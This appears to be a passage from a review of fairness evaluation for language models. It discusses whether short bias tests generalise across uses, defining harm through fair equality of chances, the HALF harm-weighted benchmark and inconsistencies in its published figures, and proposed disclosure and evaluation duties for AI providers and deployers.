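If fairness doesn't carry over between contexts, a quick general test should be a poor guide to any particular use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this on nine models, including GPT-4, Mixtral and several sizes of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. Their short test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. In the longer tasks, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a paragraph for people learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations, half of them held mostly by women, and generated 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation.

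They calculated three measures for both the short test and the longer tasks, all based on the male share minus the female share in each occupation. Skew is the average of these differences, and neutrality is the average of their absolute values. The stereotype score is the average when differences that favour the gender more common in the job are counted as positive and the others as negative. If a model makes 90% of engineers men and 90% of nurses women, the differences are 0.8 and −0.8, so skew is 0 but neutrality and the stereotype score are both 0.8.

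None of the three measures on the short test correlated significantly with its counterparts on the longer tasks. The least biased model on the short test was also the least biased on the longer tasks no more often than expected by chance. In an earlier version of the study, the middle-sized Llama 2 model had the least bias on all three measures on the short test, but in only two of nine comparisons on the longer tasks. Picking one of the three sizes at random would have been right in three of the nine on average.

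With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it does show that nobody should assume a strong one. The longer tasks aren't a general substitute either. Their results were largely uncorrelated with each other, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped user profiles. Lum and colleagues also didn't base their prompts on a systematic review of how people phrase such requests, and they measured the texts but not their effect on readers.

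### Defining the harm first

An evaluator who can't rely on a general test has to decide what would be unfair in a particular use. Truong and colleagues propose doing this before choosing a metric, with a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. The evaluator specifies the benefit or harm at stake (b), the morally arbitrary factors that shouldn't affect it (s), and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference (d). A system h is fair if

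F^h(b | s, d) = F^h(b | s′, d)

for every level of d and any two values s and s′. F^h is the distribution of benefits or harms that the system produces. People who are alike in the decisive respects must therefore have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary traits.

The principle clarifies the assumptions behind several of the earlier measures. In the hiring example, the benefit is an interview and the arbitrary factor is the applicant's group. The formula becomes equalized odds if being qualified is the decisive factor, and the classifier passes, but it becomes statistical parity if nothing is decisive, and the classifier fails. An evaluator who prefers one result has to defend a view about whether qualifications should be decisive, which is easier to discuss than a choice between two formulas. Whether a trait is arbitrary or decisive can also depend on the question, since a person's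 sex is arbitrary when they ask about tax but may be decisive when they ask about abdominal pain.

Skipping this step can produce a test that measures the wrong thing. Truong and colleagues mention toxicity detectors that did not account for differences in dialect and culture, and so flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other content. A chatbot evaluation that used such a detector could penalise the model for writing in a dialect.

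The principle doesn't determine which factors are decisive, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that it does. It also doesn't limit differences between levels of d, so two applicants with almost the same qualifications could have very different prospects, which the similarity condition would rule out. For stories and pictures, measuring b is the harder task, because the harm may be a slight change in what many readers believe.

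### Weighting bias by harm

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) ties evaluation to use in another way, by giving more weight to applications where bias could do more damage. The benchmark covers nine applications with 12 datasets.

| Harm | Applications | Weight per dataset | Datasets | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | medicine, law, recruitment, mental health | 3 | 6 | 67% |
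| Moderate | education, recommendations, translation | 2 | 3 | 22% |
| Mild | news summaries, general chatbots | 1 | 3 | 11% |

The score is a weighted average of the dataset scores and runs from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning less bias. The stated ratio of severe to mild weights is 3:1, but the severe category has twice as many datasets, so it counts six times as much in total. Mekky and colleagues accept that the weights are value judgements and invite users to change them. They themselves would treat the translation of medical instructions as severe.

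They tested eight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that a model's fairness in one application poorly predicted its fairness in another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 out of 1 for film recommendations and 0.10 on one of two mental health datasets. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.87 for education and 0.16 for recommendations. These results support Anthis and colleagues' argument about contexts, and they cover a wider range of tasks than Lum's study.

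They also report that weighting by harm changes the ranking substantially, but their figures don't support this, because the published unweighted scores don't match the plain averages of the 12 dataset scores in the same table.

| Model | Weighted score | Unweighted, as published | Plain average of the 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.5 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
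| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.9 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

In the published figures, weighting moves GPT-4.1 from second place to fifth. By the plain average, GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights, and the only change among these five models is that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini swap places. Weighting by harm may still be right in principle, but it made little difference here.

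Each dataset score also depends on how many standard deviations a model lies from the average of the eight, so a model with average bias gets 0.5 even if all eight are badly biased. GPT-4.1 got 0.10 for mental health because its accuracy score dropped by only 1.7 to 2.8 points when the prompt mentioned a person's group, while most of the other models changed less. A hospital therefore can't use the total to decide whether any of these models is fair enough.

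In law, the three Llama models had the best fairness scores, between 0.75 and 0.78, because they performed about equally badly for every group. Their accuracy scores were between 12% and 26%, compared with 42% to 68% for the other models. Refusals also affect the results. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 2,200 requests for film recommendations, and 99.4% of those requests described the user as a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute these refusals to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but they describe similar refusals in mental health as discrimination. The overall HALF score hides this inconsistency, so the scores for each application are more useful.

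### Duties to disclose and evaluate

Outsiders can't design tests for particular uses unless they know what those uses are. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes duties for providers and deployers. Providers make a model available to others, as OpenAI does through its programming interface and Meta does with Llama. Deployers build a model into a product or use it internally, as the payment company Klarna does with its customer assistant.

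Providers would have to disclose whom they supply, and either study how their decisions during development affect fairness later or release enough information for outside researchers to do so. Raman and her co-authors doubt that a provider can ensure fairness by choosing its training data carefully, because researchers know too little about how such choices affect the eventual uses. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, would have to disclose information about their users and how the system adapts to them, and test for harm at several levels. For example, a speech recognition program may make more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a court may then put those errors into its official record, and many such records can deepen inequality across society.

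A Fairness Card records how someone tested a model, while these disclosures would show whether the test resembled actual use. Raman and colleagues argue that publicity can also change behaviour, and cite audits after which companies altered their products or police forces suspended the ones they used. But they accept that transparency guarantees nothing if the people harmed have no means of redress. New York City's hiring law has this weakness because it sets no minimum impact ratio.

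They deliberately avoid requiring particular outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because a general-purpose model has no single context in which to justify the figure. This is a good reason not to impose such a threshold on a provider, but a weaker one for an employer who uses the model to screen applicants. The employer knows the job, the applicants and the decision, and a regulator could set a limit for that use.
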